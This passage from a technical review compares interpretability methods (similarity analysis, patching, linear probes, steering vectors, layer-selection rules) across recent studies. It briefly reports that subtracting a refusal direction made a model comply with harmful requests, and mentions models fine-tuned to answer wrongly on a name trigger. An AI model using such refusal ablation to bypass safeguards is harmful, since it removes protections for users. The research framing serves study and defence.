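Opiełka and colleagues compared similarity and patching more directly by using both to rank the same attention heads. They studied seven relations between words, such as antonym, synonym and cause, each in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice. Each combination had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050.

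For the similarity ranking they used representational similarity analysis:

1. Record a head's output at the last token of every prompt.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between the outputs for every pair of prompts.
3. Build a second matrix with a 1 for each pair of prompts that illustrate the same relation, whatever their format, and a 0 for every other pair.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two matrices, using each pair once and leaving out the diagonal.

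This closely resembles kernel-target alignment, which also compares a similarity matrix with one built from labels. Leaving out the diagonal avoids the main source of bias in ordinary CKA.

The two rankings had few heads in common. The last column of the table gives the overlap expected between two randomly chosen sets of 100 heads.

| Model | Shared heads in the top 20 | Shared heads in the top 100 | Expected by chance in the top 100 |
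|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The two top-100 lists share more heads than chance would produce, but most of the heads on them appear in only one list. When averaged over all the heads in each layer, the two scores had similar profiles across layers, so either method would have given much the same rough estimate of depth.

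Opiełka and colleagues added up the outputs of the top heads from each ranking. They call the sum a concept vector if the heads were ranked by similarity and a function vector if they were ranked by patching. Function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice prompts for the same relation, so function vectors depend on the prompt's format as well as the relation.

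To test whether concept vectors can affect behaviour, the researchers wrote prompts that mixed antonyms with translations into French. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B had to continue after "salty". Without intervention, it gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" a probability of 2%. Adding an antonym vector raised these continuations most, in percentage points:

| Prompts used to make the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
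|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended French | Fragment of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The heads that patching ranked low can therefore influence the output. They had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. This may explain why patching missed them, since a corrupted prompt doesn't contain the relation either. They seem able to strengthen a relation already present but not to create one. It is unclear whether the model normally uses them to recognise a relation before other heads act on it, or whether they are a backup.

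In an earlier study, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), the same researchers checked whether patching had missed these heads because it used only English prompts. Adding French and multiple-choice prompts left 89% of the top 100 heads unchanged. They also found that concept vectors sometimes matched the right relation when the model's answer was wrong. In these cases, a detector would identify the concept correctly but predict the output poorly.

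The similarity ranking could miss a head that represents only antonyms, because it scores heads higher when they separate all seven relations at once.

### Harmful and harmless requests

Researchers have also used similarity at each layer to find where a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* reports that a small block of neighbouring layers in the middle of the network is crucial for this distinction. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a typical design. It forms 500 benign–benign, 500 harmful–harmful and 500 mixed pairs from 100 benign and 100 harmful prompts, and compares the cosine similarities of their last-token activations at every layer.

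A little algebra shows what such a comparison measures. Rescale every activation to length 1, and let b and h be the means of the benign and harmful activations. Over many pairs, the average cosine approaches ‖b‖² for benign pairs, ‖h‖² for harmful pairs and b·h for mixed ones. It follows that

‖b − h‖² = benign average + harmful average − 2 × mixed average

All three averages are needed to calculate the squared distance between the class means, which difference-in-means also relies on. For example, if the averages are 0.70 for benign pairs, 0.90 for harmful pairs and 0.75 for mixed pairs, the squared distance is 0.10. But comparing only the benign and mixed pairs would suggest no separation, because benign prompts look slightly more similar to harmful prompts than to each other. The study of reasoning models includes all three kinds of pair at the start of the model's reasoning, but only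 harmful and mixed pairs at the final answer.

Even a correct distance may reflect a concept other than the intended one. *HARC* (2026) derives separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. The cosine similarity between them peaks around layer 12 and drops between layers 20 and 28. At layer 12, a gap between harmful and harmless prompts could therefore reflect recognition of harm, preparation to refuse, or both.

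Harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse raise a similar problem. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of probe at every layer of three models to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones. The probes were accurate, but they classified most wrongly refused prompts as malicious. The layers where the probes work well may therefore separate prompts by whether they sound dangerous rather than by whether they are malicious.

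### Where the probe score rises fastest

A probe's scores across layers also suggest where a concept forms. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) defines the "belief point" as the layer with the largest single-step rise in the average score of positive examples. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the belief point was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16, it was layer 14 for toxicity but layer 1 for truthfulness.

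The definition ignores the negative examples, so it can pick a layer where the score rises for both classes. The score is also an unnormalized projection, and activation vectors often get longer with depth, so part of a rise in later layers may reflect that added length.

Palit and colleagues then traced how the model produces the probe score. They replaced the model's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders, which approximate MLP outputs as sums of sparse features, each active on few inputs. A feature can contribute to the outputs of several later layers. With the transcoders in place, the researchers could trace each feature's influence on the probe score and, separately, on the next word.

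For toxicity, two features in the first layer carried most of the signal. One responds to insults about people's intelligence, and the other to strong expletives and slurs. The belief point, where the rise was steepest, was at layer 22, far from where the most useful information first appeared. However, the first layer doesn't necessarily compute toxicity in full, since a feature for slurs would also respond to a neutral report that quotes one.

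The researchers also removed features that mattered only for the probe score or only for the next word. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

| Concept and features removed | Average probe score before | After | Next word changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, probe only | 102.5 | 41.3 | 0% |
| Toxicity, next word only | 102.5 | 101.8 | 100% |
| Truthfulness, probe only | 41.9 | 29.8 | 25% |
| Truthfulness, next word only | 41.9 | 41.8 | 100% |

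This confirms that the tracing found features that produce the probe score, and that much of what a probe detects can have no effect on the next word. The separation was less clear for truthfulness, and in Llama-3.2-1B removing the probe-only features left the score almost unchanged.

### Zones instead of a single layer

A single belief point or best layer makes sense only if a concept forms once. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, followed seven concepts, including sentiment and negation, through 35 models and found that many of them became easier to separate at several depths. His measure of separation at layer ℓ is

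S(ℓ) = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ / √(½(tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋))

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariances within the two classes, so that each trace is a class's total variance. The measure needs no training, but it counts variation in every direction, relevant or not. In the earlier three-coordinate layer, where a probe was almost perfect, S is only 0.2.

Henry plots S against depth and cuts the curve at the low points between its peaks. He calls each segment a concept allocation zone. He also uses velocity, the smoothed change in S from one layer to the next, and coherence, the share of a layer's total variance that lies along its first principal component. That component need not be the direction that separates the classes.

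Each concept had an average of 2.2 zones per model. In Pythia-1.4B, the concept of temporal order had peaks at layers 4 and 12. When Henry removed the concept direction, separation fell by 46.5% in the shallow zone and 77.5% in the deep one. A search for the single best layer would have missed the shallow zone.

The zones are defined so that every layer belongs to one. For the concept of causation in GPT-2 XL, a single zone spans all 48 layers. A layer's membership in a zone is therefore weak evidence of where a concept is formed, and the shape of the curve is more informative.

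Henry predicted that the best place to intervene would be the middle of a zone. In version 2 of the paper, from August 2026, he retracts several claims made in the May version and reports that this prediction is unsupported. In models that encode a concept redundantly, the best place to intervene was after the zone. He now treats where the causal effect occurs as a separate question that cannot be answered by locating the zones. He also did not test whether CKA between layers is high within zones and low at their boundaries.

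### Directions that rotate

A companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), measures how the concept direction changes within a zone. Across 17 concepts and 29 models, the average cosine between the difference-in-means directions at the start and end of a zone was 0.285. Estimation error alone would have lowered the cosine only to about 0.97, so it does not explain the change.

Suppose the layers in a zone keep the initial difference between the classes in the residual stream and add a perpendicular one. A cosine of 0.285 then means that the added part accounts for 92% of the squared length of the final difference, so most of what distinguishes the classes at the end would have entered during the zone. Some of the added part may be a consequence of the concept, such as a change in the predicted next word, rather than the concept itself.

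This seemed to imply that a concept direction should be taken after the rotation stops. Henry compared the first layer after a zone, which he calls the handoff layer, with the layer of peak separation. The handoff layer did better in 341 of 493 combinations of concept and model. But when he compared handoff layers with other layers at matched depth, they did better in only 263, which is no better than chance. The advantage came from the handoff layer being deeper, not from the rotation having ended. Version 2 of the paper also withdraws several earlier claims and replaces a faulty control with a corrected one that reverses the original conclusion.

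Removing the concept direction at the handoff layer lowered separation by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. The random baseline is easy to beat, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions contains almost none of the difference between the classes. The experiment also measured only the separation of activations, so it shows that the direction matters for reading the concept from them, but not that it affects the model's behaviour.

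### How the choice of measure moves the location

Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026), in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, tested whether a location survives a change of data or of measure. They asked whether five models distinguish questions that mainly need knowledge, such as anatomy, from questions that mainly need reasoning, such as formal logic. At each layer they examined the attention or other token-mixing output, the MLP output and the residual stream. They picked the site with the highest value of

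R = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / (tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₀)

calculated after PCA. Apart from the PCA, R is half the square of Henry's separation score, so the two measures rank sites in the same order.

The distinction was readable in all five models. Probes tested on subjects that they had not seen in training reached an F1 of 0.78 to 0.81, averaged over the two classes. The selected site was much less stable across three sets of tasks. Two sets came from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, collections of exam questions, and the third mixed different benchmarks:

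| Model | MMLU-Pro | MMLU | Mixed benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Layer 3, MLP | Layer 3, MLP | Layer 5, token mixing |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Layer 0, MLP | Layer 0, MLP | Layer 8, token mixing |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Layer 1, token mixing | Layer 2, MLP | Layer 11, token mixing |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Layer 11, MLP | Layer 1, token mixing | Layer 5, MLP |
| Gemma 4 31B | Layer 12, token mixing | Layer 23, MLP | Layer 14, MLP |

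No model had the same site across all three datasets. A further test used only the MMLU data and replaced the measure with one that whitens the activations, at three strengths of regularisation. The whitened measure gave a different site from the original measure in all 15 combinations of model and strength.

For example, suppose a second layer's class means are 2 units apart, as in the earlier three-coordinate layer, but both of its varying coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 within each class. R is higher for the second layer (1, against 0.02 for the three-coordinate layer). The whitened squared distance is higher for the three-coordinate layer (400, against 4 for the second), where a probe would also do better.

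There may also have been no single location to find. A classifier that used only the text of the questions did almost as well as one that used the activations, and the difference was not significant in any model. The label may therefore correspond to a mixture of topics and wording rather than one concept inside the network. The test had limited sensitivity, though, so it could have missed a moderate difference in processing.

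### Testing a recovered subspace

Agreement on a layer doesn't establish which direction or subspace holds the concept. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tested this by intervention for six concepts with many possible values: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. It compared ten methods on four models.

Most of the methods produce an affine subspace, a set of points of the form Lq + b. The columns of L are directions, q contains the coordinates along them, and b is an offset, which the researchers set to the mean activation for the concept. They drew random points s from the subspace and replaced the model's activation h with

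(1 − α)h + αs

while it answered an unrelated request. If the subspace holds the concept "animals", the answers should mention animals, and many different ones. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, fluency and following the request. The researchers calculated a fourth grade for diversity and combined the four with a harmonic mean. These are some of the results for Gemma-3-1B:

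| Source of the points | Combined score |
|---|---|
| One difference-in-means direction, no offset | 1.04 |
| Differences between the means of individual values, with offset | 1.59 |
| PCA, with offset | 1.58 |
| Linear probe, with offset | 1.54 |
| Random directions around the concept mean | 1.39 |
| Prompting the model to include the concept | 0.98 |

Much of the advantage that subspaces have over single directions in the table comes from the offset. In one model, random directions around the concept mean did nearly as well as the recovered subspaces. In the other three, random directions did much worse, so the recovered directions mattered too. Appapogu and colleagues confirmed the offset's role by removing it, which lowered the scores in all four models. One possible reason is that activations normally lie far from the origin, and replacing them with points near it disrupts the model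 regardless of the directions used.

For days of the week, a curve through the average activation for each day scored 1.93 on Gemma-3-27B, compared with 1.87 for prompting. But prompting did better than the curve on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B, and no method beat prompting consistently.

These interventions show whether points in a subspace are enough to evoke a concept, which is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy. They don't show that the model uses the same subspace when the concept of animals arises without intervention. Appapogu and colleagues also tested only one middle-to-late layer in each model, partly because one of the methods needs sparse autoencoders and ready-made ones were available for that layer. The methods could rank differently at another layer.

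## Which method picks the best layer?

The best layer depends on whether the goal is to read a concept or to steer the model with it. For reading a concept from inputs similar to the training examples, many layers often work about equally well, and training a simple probe at each layer is enough to find a good one. The best layer for steering is harder to predict, because a probe can be over 93% accurate at a layer where adding the concept direction barely changes the output. Hardly anyone has tested CKA or cosine distance for choosing a layer.

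*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chose layers for detection and steering separately. For detection, the paper picked the single layer with the best detection score. For steering, it added a concept direction at one layer at a time and measured the effect. Because the effect was spread over several layers, the paper picked the five neighbouring layers with the largest total effect. The best layer can differ again when a detector has to work on inputs unlike its training examples.

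### Scoring the choice of a layer

The usual reference point is the oracle layer, which researchers find by trying every layer on the final measure. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, score a choice of layer in four ways:

- The gain over the last layer is the score at the chosen layer minus the score at the last one, in percentage points.
- The gap to the oracle is the best score at any layer minus the score at the chosen one.
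- Hit@1 is 1 if the chosen layer is the best one and 0 otherwise.
- Hit@3 is 1 if the chosen layer is among the best three and 0 otherwise.

They average each of these over many combinations of model and dataset. Suppose that a probe's AUROC at the five layers of a small network is 0.70, 0.84, 0.85, 0.83 and 0.80. The possible choices then score as follows:

| Layer chosen | AUROC | Gain over last layer | Gap to oracle | Hit@1 | Hit@3 |
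|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | −10 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.84 | +4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.85 | +5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.83 | +3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The gain and the gap always add up to the most that any choice could gain over the last layer, which is 5 here. Hit rates are harder to compare between models, because a random choice has a hit@3 of 0.6 with five layers but only 0.09 with 32. If 20 layers score within a tenth of a point of each other, a miss barely lowers the score. The oracle's score is also inflated, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck, so no selector should be expected to close the gap completely.

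### Reading a concept from familiar inputs

Several layers often nearly tie for the best score. In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) trained a logistic probe at each layer of several models to distinguish six emotions using the last token's activation. On one dataset, with an instruction to identify the emotion, the probes at layers 15 to 31 of Llama-3.1-8B all had accuracies between 79% and 81%, so any of these 17 layers would do.

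The prompt had a much larger effect. On Twitter posts with no instruction, accuracy peaked at 57%, between layers 3 and 7. A short instruction to identify the emotion raised the peak to 81% and moved it to layers 25 to 27. With a longer instruction that had the same purpose, accuracy peaked at only 58%, at layers 5 to 9. A choice of layer therefore applies only to the prompt used to make it. Someone who chose layer 7 without an instruction and kept it after adding the short one would get 63% instead of 81%.

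A common way to choose is by class separability. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, did this for safe and unsafe prompts in four steps:

1. Calculate the LDA direction at every layer from 250 safe and 250 unsafe prompts.
2. Project 100 validation prompts onto each layer's direction and calculate the AUROC.
3. Choose the layer with the highest AUROC.
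4. Train the final classifier on that layer alone.

This method was compared with training and testing a logistic probe at every layer of eight models, on data that included prompt injections and toxic text. The AUROC at the chosen layer was always within 0.015 of the AUROC at the best layer.

This is good evidence that separability works for reading, but not surprising, since LDA is itself a linear classifier and the method still needs labels. The result may also be partly due to near-ties between layers, because the validation set is small. An AUROC of 0.95 estimated from 50 positive and 50 negative examples has a standard error of about 0.02, which is more than the 0.015 tolerance, although using the same examples at every layer cancels some of the error.

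Ermellino and colleagues also tested the chosen layer by changing its activations, but they measured only the effect on the probe. They subtracted α times the probe's unit-length direction, w/‖w‖, from an unsafe prompt's activation h and ran the same probe on the result. The new score is w·h + b − α‖w‖, where b is the probe's bias, so a large enough α always changes the probe's label from "unsafe" to "safe". The test doesn't measure the model's behavior, so it doesn't support using the layer for steering.

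### Reading a concept from unfamiliar inputs

The layer with the highest validation score may be too late in the network if the detector has to work on a different kind of input. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* studies models fine-tuned to answer questions correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". The paper trains probes on Alice's prompts and tests them on Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe can learn to read either. On Bob's prompts, probes in middle layers usually still report the correct answer, but probes in later layers sometimes report the model's false one.

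The researchers therefore proposed using the earliest informative layer, which is the first layer ℓ that satisfies

AUROC(ℓ) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (highest AUROC − 0.5)

with every AUROC measured on validation examples of the same kind as the training ones. In the five-layer example, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.35, or 0.8325, so the rule chooses layer 2 instead of layer 3. It gives up at most 5% of the probe's advantage over chance in return for avoiding later layers.

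In the hardest test, the probes were trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. At the layer chosen by the rule, a logistic probe recovered 68% of the AUROC gap between a probe that had learned Bob's answers (0.53) and one trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts (0.87). The researchers based the rule on layer curves from the same models, so this is not an independent test. The rule also assumes that the model forms the concept before it prepares its output, which may not hold for every concept.

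### Choosing without labels

Batra and colleagues asked whether the geometry of the activations can reveal a good layer before anyone has labelled the data. Their Stable Geometry Index gives each layer the score

G = R + C + S + P

All four terms are rescaled across the layers of one model on one dataset.

- R is high when a power law fits the layer's singular values badly.
- C is high when the activations spread over many directions. It uses the effective rank, exp(−Σ πᵢ log πᵢ), where πᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of them all. If k directions are equally strong and the rest are negligible, the effective rank is k.
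- S is high when the largest singular value is not too many times the smallest, and when neighbouring points spread out in many dimensions.
- P depends only on depth. It is proportional to d⁴(1 − d), where d is the layer's position as a fraction of the model's depth, and peaks at d = 0.8.

The main test covered 383 combinations of model, dataset and probe set-up, using 12 encoders. Encoders are models such as BERT in which every token can draw on the whole text. These are some of the results:

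| How the layer was chosen | Gain over last layer | Gap to oracle | Hit@1 | Hit@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Geometry Index | 1.20 | 1.80 | 0.285 | 0.517 |
| Highest effective rank | 0.45 | 2.55 | 0.238 | 0.428 |
| Always the last layer | 0 | 3.00 | 0.235 | 0.389 |
| Lowest anisotropy | −0.88 | 3.88 | 0.214 | 0.394 |
| Oracle | 3.00 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The index achieved 40% of the possible gain without using any labels from the task. However, Batra and colleagues based the shape of P on earlier studies of where probes work best, so labelled data influenced the index indirectly. P contributes at most 1 point to a maximum score of about 7, but removing it reduced the gain from 1.20 to 0.73. Batra and colleagues also compared variants of the formula on the same 383 combinations, so the final version may do worse on new ones.

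The results are much weaker for decoders, the type of model behind chat assistants, where the gain was only 0.11 points across 48 combinations of small models and multiple-choice questions. A score computed without labels also cannot distinguish between concepts. Given the same reviews and prompt, the index must pick the same layer for detecting sentiment as for topic.

### How averaging over tokens shifts the layer

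Batra and colleagues also located the best layer in all 25 of their models, across 13 datasets. The best layer was in the first third of the model in 61.1% of cases when they averaged the activations over all tokens. It was in the last third in 66.8% of cases when they used only the CLS token, a special token that encoders place at the start of a text.

This makes sense given how a transformer moves information. Suppose that the only negative word in a ten-word review is "terrible". Before any attention, the average of the ten word embeddings already contains one tenth of the vector for "terrible", which may be enough for a probe. The CLS token's activation contains nothing about that word until attention copies it there. Averaging therefore makes evidence from individual words available early, while that evidence reaches a single token only over several layers.

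The difference may come partly from the tasks, since every case with averaging was a classification task and many of the CLS cases were not. On classification, averaging usually performed better, and its best layer was usually earlier. When Batra and colleagues compared the two on the same model, dataset and probe type, the best averaged layer beat the best CLS layer 96.3% of the time, by 8.3 percentage points on average.

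### Why an accurate probe can choose a bad layer for steering

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, compared several ways of choosing a layer for steering. The main model was Gemma-2-2B, whose 26 layers are numbered 0 to 25. The prompts, such as "Paris is the capital of" (France) and "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," (Thursday), fell into five families and all had single-token answers.

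For each family, Billa picked a target answer, such as "November", and calculated the difference between the mean activation of the prompts with that answer and the mean of the others. Billa then added this difference to the other prompts' activations, one layer at a time, and measured how much the probability of the target answer rose. The table shows the average rise at the layers that different methods chose:

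| Family | Oracle layer | Layer with the most accurate probe | Output-projection rule | Always layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.113 | 0.130 | 0.120 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.034 | 0.084 | 0.066 |
| Word changes | 0.244 | Not reported | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| Analogies | 0.149 | Not reported | 0.149 | 0.149 |

The logistic probe had a cross-validated accuracy above 93% at every layer in all five families, so its accuracy was little help in choosing a layer. Steering at the probe's best layer achieved 87% of the oracle's effect for arithmetic, but that method's best layer for sequences was almost useless for steering.

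Billa's explanation is that a logistic probe can separate any two groups in 2,304 dimensions. This would explain high accuracy on the training data, but cross-validation measures accuracy on held-out prompts. Unequal classes are another possible cause. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts have the answer "November", so if the probe had to separate these from the rest, it could be right 97.7% of the time by always answering "no". For the arithmetic and geography targets, always answering "no" would give 88% and 90%. AUROC might have distinguished between the layers better than accuracy did.

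### The output-projection rule

Billa's own rule uses the way a language model produces its next token. After the last layer, the model rescales the activation and multiplies it by a matrix W_U, called the unembedding, which gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. The rule applies the same step to each earlier layer, a technique called the logit lens:

token scores(ℓ) = W_U · norm(h(ℓ))

At each layer, Billa calculates the share of prompts for which the correct answer gets the highest score, then steers at the layer where this share is largest. The method requires no training and adds about 10% to the computation needed to run the model on the prompts.

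The rule tracks how well steering works because the residual stream carries an added vector forward to the output. If d is the added vector and the remaining layers do little to it, the token scores change by roughly W_U · norm(d). Steering works when this change favours the target token. Ranked by this change, the target came third out of about 256,000 tokens on prompts about continents, where steering had a clear effect. It came below 13,000th on prompts about even and odd numbers, where steering did almost nothing. A probe can use any direction that separates the prompts, including one that has no effect on the token scores.

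In Gemma-2-2B, the share of correct answers was zero for layers 0 to 15 in all five families and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Since the rule always chose a late layer, the fairest comparison is with a fixed late layer. Always using layer 24 gave the same result as the rule for three families and was only slightly worse for the other two, so there is little evidence that the rule works much better than always steering near the end.

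The geography result also depends on whether the final layer is included. When Billa allowed all 26 layers, the rule chose layer 25, where steering had 0.1% of the oracle's effect. The table excludes the final layer, on the grounds that the logit lens behaves anomalously there, and the rule then makes a perfect choice.

The experiment is also biased toward the rule, because both the rule and the measure of success are based on the score of a single next token. For the pair "dangerous" and "safe", the correct answer did not have the highest score at any layer, and steering raised the target's probability by only 0.001. The direction did not make the model output one particular word, but the model may still have a concept of danger, and steering might still change how it responds to a dangerous request.

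Separability did better for a broader behaviour, refusal. Billa measured how well the refusal direction separated 40 harmful prompts from 40 harmless ones in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and found that this had a rank correlation of 0.945 with the effect of steering at the same layer. Subtracting the direction at layer 13 made the model comply with harmful requests, while subtracting it at layer 0 changed nothing.

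### Separability, agreement and spread

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, tested separability on more models and added a score based on cosine similarity. They steered five models towards six personality traits using difference-in-means directions from about 700 matched pairs, then measured the probability of the answer that fits the trait. They compared these ways of choosing a layer:

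- Separability is the share of the variance along the steering direction that lies between the classes.
- LayerNavigator, an earlier method, adds the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering direction. This is high when the pairs agree about the direction.
- TopoSteer, their own method, ignores the average difference and measures how far apart the pairs' differences are from one another. It standardises the activations and takes the total length of the shortest network of links that connects all the differences.

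With steering at a single layer, the average probabilities in per cent were:

| Model | No steering | Random layer | Separability | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 |
| Qwen 3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 |

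Choosing the layer by separability alone was no better on average than choosing one at random, and on Qwen 3B it made the model worse than no steering. Adding the cosine term improved results in four of the five models, and the average gain across all five was 1.2 points.

Nguyen and colleagues report that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, some of which steered at two or three layers at once. That count uses the better of two versions of their score in each comparison. The version in the table won seven comparisons, lost seven and tied one. The other version, which first rescales every difference to length 1, reached 71.8% on Qwen 3B.

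That second version gives a higher score when the pairs' differences point in varied directions, while LayerNavigator's cosine term gives a higher score when they point the same way. Both did better on average than separability alone, so it is unclear which property makes a layer good for steering.

*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses separability to filter layers instead of ranking them. It steers at every layer where the steering direction classifies the data it came from with an F1 above 0.7. This removes layers where the direction classifies poorly. Billa's results suggest that it could still keep layers where the direction classifies well but steering with it has no effect.

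Trying the layers directly is still more reliable. Nguyen and colleagues compared TopoSteer with a method that steers at candidate layers on labelled prompts and learns which ones suit each input. The direct method averaged 81.3%, compared with 78.9% for TopoSteer, and took 15.9 minutes per model instead of 8.4. *Where to Steer* (2026) also predicts a separate layer for each input, and its fixed-layer baseline comes from a sweep of all the layers. Since the direct method took only about 16 minutes, most people steering a moderate-sized model have little reason to rely on a shortcut.

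### CKA and cosine distance as selectors

No published work appears to have tested whether the layer with the highest kernel-target alignment, or the largest cosine distance between classes, works well for detection or steering. LayerNavigator's cosine term comes closest, but it compares each pair's difference with the average difference, not positive examples with negative ones.

Batra and colleagues tested cosine similarity without labels. Choosing the layer with the lowest anisotropy, estimated from 100,000 random pairs of inputs, gave a result 0.88 points worse than always using the last layer.

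Another approach is to follow the cosine between the concept directions at neighbouring layers. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered 14 models towards using analogies and found that the best layers were consistently near the point where the direction stops changing quickly. It chose those layers with a full sweep, though, and looked at the cosines only afterwards. A similar pattern in Henry's experiments disappeared when he compared layers at matched depth.

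*Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) uses CKA to choose layers for a different purpose, speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by drafting several tokens ahead and then checking them. The researchers calculated the CKA between every pair of layers and looked for places where one layer's scores differed sharply from the next layer's. They treated these jumps as boundaries between blocks of similar layers and used them to select a varied set of layers.

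A boundary does not show which side is better for reading a concept, and it may be hard to find. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) reports that CKA between successive layers was often uniformly high, so its low points gave little information. In one image network, the other measures in the study showed the main change at layers 5 and 6, while CKA was lowest at layer 4.

In Ding and colleagues' experiments on BERT, CKA distances between layers closely tracked differences in probe accuracy, which gives some reason to expect CKA to be useful. But a distance has no sign, so it doesn't show which layer has the higher probe accuracy. Kernel-target alignment does rank layers, and testing it would take little extra work because researchers who have trained a probe at every layer already have the activations and labels it needs.

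## Which method detects concepts most accurately?

Linear probes and difference-in-means are the most accurate methods when new inputs resemble the training examples. They are about equally accurate in the main text benchmark, while probes are more accurate in the main image benchmark. LAT does much worse in both, though the benchmarks use simplified versions of it. On unfamiliar inputs, the training data and the rule for combining token scores can matter more than the choice between these methods.

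### Five hundred concepts in text

*AxBench* provides the main direct comparison on text. It takes its concepts from lists made for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that learn without labels to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a very large set. It uses 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Each concept has 144 training passages, half positive, and about 72 test passages. Some negative test passages are deliberately hard because they use a word related to the concept in a different sense.

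Each detector scores every token, and the benchmark combines these into a score for the passage. The paper describes this step in two ways, as taking the highest token score and, where it presents the results, as taking the mean. The AUROCs were:

| Method | Average | Range over the four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.921–0.955 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.933–0.946 |
| Asking a language model to rate the passage | 0.929 | 0.910–0.943 |
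| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.907–0.924 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | 0.904–0.931 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.572–0.809 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.631–0.755 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.559–0.714 |

The difference between the top two methods, difference-in-means and the probe, is not statistically significant, and which one leads depends on the layer. In the larger model, difference-in-means had the higher AUROC at layer 20 (0.955 to 0.933), but the probe did at layer 31 (0.942 to 0.921). The language model rated passages on a scale from 0 to 2, which may have produced many ties and lowered its AUROC.

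The SAE score depends heavily on how the feature is chosen, as the two SAE rows differ in this step. Choosing the feature whose automatically written description matches the concept gave a score of 0.695. Choosing the feature with the best AUROC on the training passages raised it to 0.917, so the descriptions were a larger problem than the features.

### Why LAT falls so far behind

LAT and difference-in-means had the same token activations to work with, but LAT did not use the labels to find its direction. *AxBench* pairs tokens at random, so about half of the pairs come from the same class and contain no information about the difference between the classes. Apart from the rescaling to length 1, the covariance of the differences is

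2Σ_W + ½ΔμΔμᵀ

where Σ_W is the covariance within the classes and Δμ is the difference between their means. Suppose that the noisiest unrelated direction has standard deviation σ, and that activations vary little along Δμ within each class. The first principal component then follows the concept only if ‖Δμ‖ is greater than 2σ.

This condition is hard for single tokens to meet, since their activations vary greatly with the word. Difference-in-means doesn't have to meet it, because averaging over all the tokens in 72 passages per class cancels most of the unrelated variation.

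One of the benchmark's checks supports this explanation. PCA and LAT performed about as well with only the positive training passages as with all of them. Positive passages alone contain no difference between the classes, so the first component must mostly have captured something other than that difference.

### What the word counts imply

The word-count baseline fits a logistic regression to the word counts of each passage and uses no neural network. Its AUROC is still only 0.028 below the best score in the table.

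One reason is that many of the concepts are close to single words. *AxBench* acknowledges that the lists lean towards such concepts and miss more abstract ones. Another reason is that GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive passages, while the Gemma model under study wrote the ordinary negative ones, so a classifier could score well by recognising GPT-4o-mini's vocabulary. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the hard negatives, which limits this shortcut, but they appear only in the test set.

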